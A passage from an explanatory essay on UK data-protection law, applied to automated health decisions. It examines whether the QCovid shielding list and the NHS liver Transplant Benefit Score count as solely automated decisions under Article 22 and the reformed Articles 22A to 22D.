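On that reading, an English health authority with a general duty to prevent illness could argue that the law already allows it to automate its invitations, while a Finnish county would probably need a new statute. The difference depends heavily on the phrase "most reasonable and proportionate". If three nurses could review everyone near the threshold in a month, the English authority would have trouble showing that sending invitations without human review meets that standard.

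### QCovid and the Shielded Patient List

During the pandemic, the government advised people at high risk from COVID-19 to "shield", which meant staying at home and avoiding contact with others. The NHS in England at first identified these people by medical condition or after a clinician's review. That left out people whose risk came from a combination of factors, such as age, ethnicity, weight and a moderate illness.

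England's Chief Medical Officer commissioned a model to combine these factors, and researchers led by the University of Oxford developed QCovid. In February 2021 NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national data systems, applied it to records from seven national datasets. NHS Digital's *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment* gives two thresholds for the combined risk of catching the virus and dying: an absolute risk of 0.5%, and a relative risk ten times that of someone of the same age and sex with no other risk factors. Young people can reach the relative threshold with an absolute risk far below 0.5%. A 35-year-old with a risk of 0.05%, for example, reaches it if a healthy person of the same age and sex has a risk of 0.005%.

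The government announced that about 1.7 million people would join the list. The UK's statistics office, the ONS, later put the number at 1.5 million, on top of the 2.2 million already on it. About 820,000 people moved up the queue for vaccination as a result, according to Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners (GPs). Pulse also reported NHS Digital figures showing that 275,000 of the new patients were under 40, and 683,000 were over 70 and already eligible for a vaccine. For the older group, the main effect of joining the list was the advice to stay at home.

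NHS Digital added these patients to the list without a clinician reviewing them first, because it wanted to act quickly and spare GPs the work. Clinicians could add or remove anyone afterwards. NHS Digital did not score people whom a clinician had already taken off the list or individually assessed as being at low or medium risk.

NHS England's *Information on an additional cohort of patients identified at increased risk* (2021), a letter to hospitals, outlines what patients would be told. Each would get a letter saying that an analysis of the combined risk factors in their central record had identified them, that they would get priority for vaccination, and that shielding was voluntary. The outline does not include the patient's own risk factors or whether any had been missing from the record.

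NHS Digital replaced missing entries with default values. The software used a body mass index of 31, which is in the obese range, if none was recorded, and the ethnicity with the highest risk if that was missing. This deliberately overestimated some people's risk so that the list would not miss those who needed protection. The GP's record showed whether a default had been used, so a doctor could check.

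The same policy, applied to the invented score, would treat a blank smoking field as "yes". The 60-year-old's risk would become 28.9%, and the clinic would send a letter. Suppose 1,000 patients have a blank field and would cross the threshold only if counted as smokers, and 150 of them smoke. The clinic would send 850 unnecessary letters to reach those 150. That may be worthwhile for a blood pressure check, but it is less obviously so for advice to stay at home for weeks.

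Some of QCovid's errors came from misleading entries. The software counted some women as having diabetes because they had previously had gestational diabetes, which develops in pregnancy and can disappear after birth. NHS Digital later said that such a woman could ask to come off the list if she had no other significant condition, her body mass index was between 16 and 41, and a blood sugar test taken after the birth and within the past year had not shown diabetes. She would still get her vaccine early.

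GPs also received a version of QCovid for individual patients, which they could use to check the result with newer information. It was used to complete 2,180 assessments in the first three months of 2022, according to the official transparency record, DHSC and NHS Digital's *Department for Health and Social Care and NHS Digital* (2022). The developers later updated this tool to account for vaccination. NHS Digital closed the Shielded Patient List on 30 June 2022, after national shielding ended.

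### Was QCovid a solely automated decision?

The transparency record describes QCovid as an aid to decision-making that does not "make automated decisions by itself". That description refers to the tool doctors used with individual patients and does not fit the February 2021 run, when the software's result put people on the list before any doctor had seen the result.

NHS Digital's account of that run does not mention Article 22. *'Leading by Science' through Covid-19* examined how Article 22 affected another pandemic system, the NHS Covid-19 Data Store, particularly the use of predictions to allocate resources. The old Article 22 fairly clearly covered the people QCovid added, because the score evaluated their health and no person took part in the decision about each of them. The Chief Medical Officer chose the threshold for the whole population, and the GP's power to remove someone was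 a safeguard that came after the decision.

The effect was probably significant too. In February 2021, being vaccinated a few weeks earlier could save a person's life. Shielding was voluntary, but people tend to take a letter from the health service seriously, and the advice could change whether they went to work or saw their family. It could also help people who had to stay off work claim statutory sick pay, which is a legal effect.

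NHS Digital could not have relied on a contract, and it did not ask 1.5 million people for consent, so it would have needed a law that authorised the decisions and a substantial public interest. Preventing deaths in a pandemic easily meets the public interest requirement. NHS Digital says it has legal permission to collect and analyse the data, but that permission does not obviously extend to letting software make decisions. At the time, section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018 also required a controller that relied on an authorising law to notify the person in writing and let them ask for a new decision by a human. The letters and the GP's power to take a patient off the list partly met these requirements.

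Under the new rule, QCovid would still be solely automated, because no one was meaningfully involved before the result took effect. It used health data, so Article 22B would still require a stricter legal basis, though the ICO's generous reading of "authorised by law" would make one easier to find. The reform would therefore have changed the argument about legal authority more than it changed patients' experience.

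People just below the thresholds could lose earlier vaccination but received no letter. NHS Digital did let GP practices look up patients who had been scored and fallen short, including whether a default value had affected the result, and suggested that GPs might want to review those close to the threshold. The invented clinic could copy this arrangement. But the safeguard depended on a GP having time to look during a mass vaccination campaign, and patients did not know there was anything to ask about. NHS Digital also did not score people whose recorded risk factors could not bring them to the threshold, so the lists left them out. If an important diagnosis was missing from one of their records, a GP would have had to notice the omission without help from the list.

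### The Transplant Benefit Score

Shielding advice could go to more people without taking it away from anyone, but a donated liver can usually save only one adult. In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which allocates donated organs in the UK, introduced the Transplant Benefit Score to decide who is offered a liver next. The score covers most livers donated after brain death. Before that, livers went first to transplant centres according to geography, and doctors at each centre chose among their own patients.

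When a liver becomes available, software uses 21 pieces of information about each waiting patient and seven about the donor to predict how much of the next five years the patient would live with this liver and how much without a transplant. The score is the difference in days, up to a maximum of about 1,826 (five years). Because the score depends on the donor, a patient can rank third for one liver and thirtieth for the next, so nobody can tell the patient a fixed place in the queue.

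Allen and colleagues reported in the *Journal of Hepatology* in 2024 that deaths on the waiting list fell after the scheme began, without worse survival after transplants. But critics argued that younger patients were losing out. Attia and colleagues tested this in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* the same year by modelling the score with data from 1,808 patients of the Scottish transplant unit. Patients aged 60 or over and those aged 25 to 49 had equally severe liver disease by the usual measures, but the typical score was about 1,300 days for the older group and 700 for the younger one.

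The main reason is the predicted survival without a transplant. The model predicted that, without one, the older patients would survive about 260 days and the younger ones about 860. With a transplant, it predicted that both groups would live for nearly all of the five years, roughly 1,600 days. A younger patient therefore had less to gain within the period the score covered.

The five-year limit can change which patient gets a liver. Suppose a 32-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 25 with one, and a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 12 with. Over a lifetime, the younger patient gains 22 years and the older one 11. But the score counts only the first five years, which makes the gain 2 years for the younger patient and 4 for the older one, so the liver goes to the 65-year-old.

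The ranking may still be right. Researchers have much better evidence about outcomes over five years than over 25, and the older patient may die before another liver arrives, while the younger one can wait. But that second reason holds only if the younger patient gets a liver in time. Attia and colleagues found that many younger patients had to become severely ill before their score made an offer likely, whereas some older patients could reach such a score with milder disease than the waiting list normally requires.

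### What a transplant surgeon can change

Doctors decide who joins the waiting list, supply the test results, and accept or decline each liver offered for a named patient. Accepting or declining an offer takes real judgement, because a surgeon may know that the organ is too large or that the patient has an infection. But a doctor who thinks the score undervalues her 32-year-old patient cannot simply move that patient up the ranking.

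A clinician therefore takes a meaningful part in deciding whether the transplant goes ahead for the top-ranked patient. The second-ranked patient is in much the same position as someone left off the nurse's list, because unless the first centre declines the liver, nobody considers whether it should have gone to them. There is a strong argument under both the old and new UK rules that the ranking is a solely automated decision about everyone the software passes over, and few decisions could affect them more significantly.

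The ICO's draft leaves little room for the argument that doctors take part at so many points, from listing to the operation, that the process as a whole is not solely automated. Neither entering the data nor designing the system counts as meaningful involvement in what the system then decides. For example, a committee of liver specialists can spend months choosing the formula without taking part in any one patient's ranking.

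NHS Blood and Transplant could hardly rely on consent, because a patient who refuses to be ranked has little chance of a liver, so agreement would not be free. A statutory power and a substantial public interest are a better basis. Someone has to compare the waiting patients within hours of an offer, and a national ranking can direct the liver to the sickest person wherever they live. Under the older arrangement, doctors chose patients within a centre, which does not show that they could compare every patient in the country at night.

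NHS Blood and Transplant has published how the score works, so patients and doctors can see that it counts only five years. A personal explanation would also show patients how the score affected them. A 32-year-old who was told "with the same blood results at the age of 62, you would have ranked higher for this liver" could see the problem, as the Finnish loan applicant did when he learned that his sex and language had counted against him. Under the Equality Act 2010, the health service would then have to justify treating people differently because of their age.

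Human intervention helps this patient much less. A reviewer could correct an outdated test result, which would help when the next liver becomes available, even if the last one has gone to someone else. But if every input is right and the patient objects to the formula, the reviewer cannot give them priority without passing over another patient. Only changing the policy for everyone would resolve that complaint.

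### Which parts of the EU rule matter in health care

The UK's abolition of the general prohibition makes little difference to either score, because both use health data and so remain restricted by Article 22B. The change is mainly useful to banks and employers. Few hospital scores fall outside Article 22B. Even a score that predicts missed appointments from age, postcode and past attendance can involve health data, because a record of visits to an oncology clinic reveals something about a person's health. The ICO also treats an intended inference about health as special category data, whether or not the inference is correct.

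For QCovid, the timing of human review mattered more than the general prohibition. If GPs had needed to approve each addition first, they could have caught some of the gestational diabetes errors, but hundreds of thousands of people would have waited longer for a vaccine. Adding people quickly and correcting mistakes later was reasonable in an emergency, but it would be harder to defend for a yearly prevention programme, where a month's delay does little harm.

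The UK's Article 22C omits the European requirement most relevant to the Transplant Benefit Score. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice held that a law authorising automated decisions must require appropriate statistical procedures and protection against discrimination. British courts may take account of that judgment, but it does not bind them because it came after the UK had left the EU. The UK GDPR's general principles of fairness and accuracy still apply, but they give a patient a less direct way to question whether five years is a suitable limit. The 32-year-old's place in the ranking depends on that limit.

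Ministers could also change who gets the safeguards. Under Article 22D they can specify by regulation that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. If they decided that a surgeon's acceptance of a liver counted as meaningful involvement in the whole allocation, the patients whom the software had passed over would lose their rights under Article 22C, even though nobody had looked at their cases.
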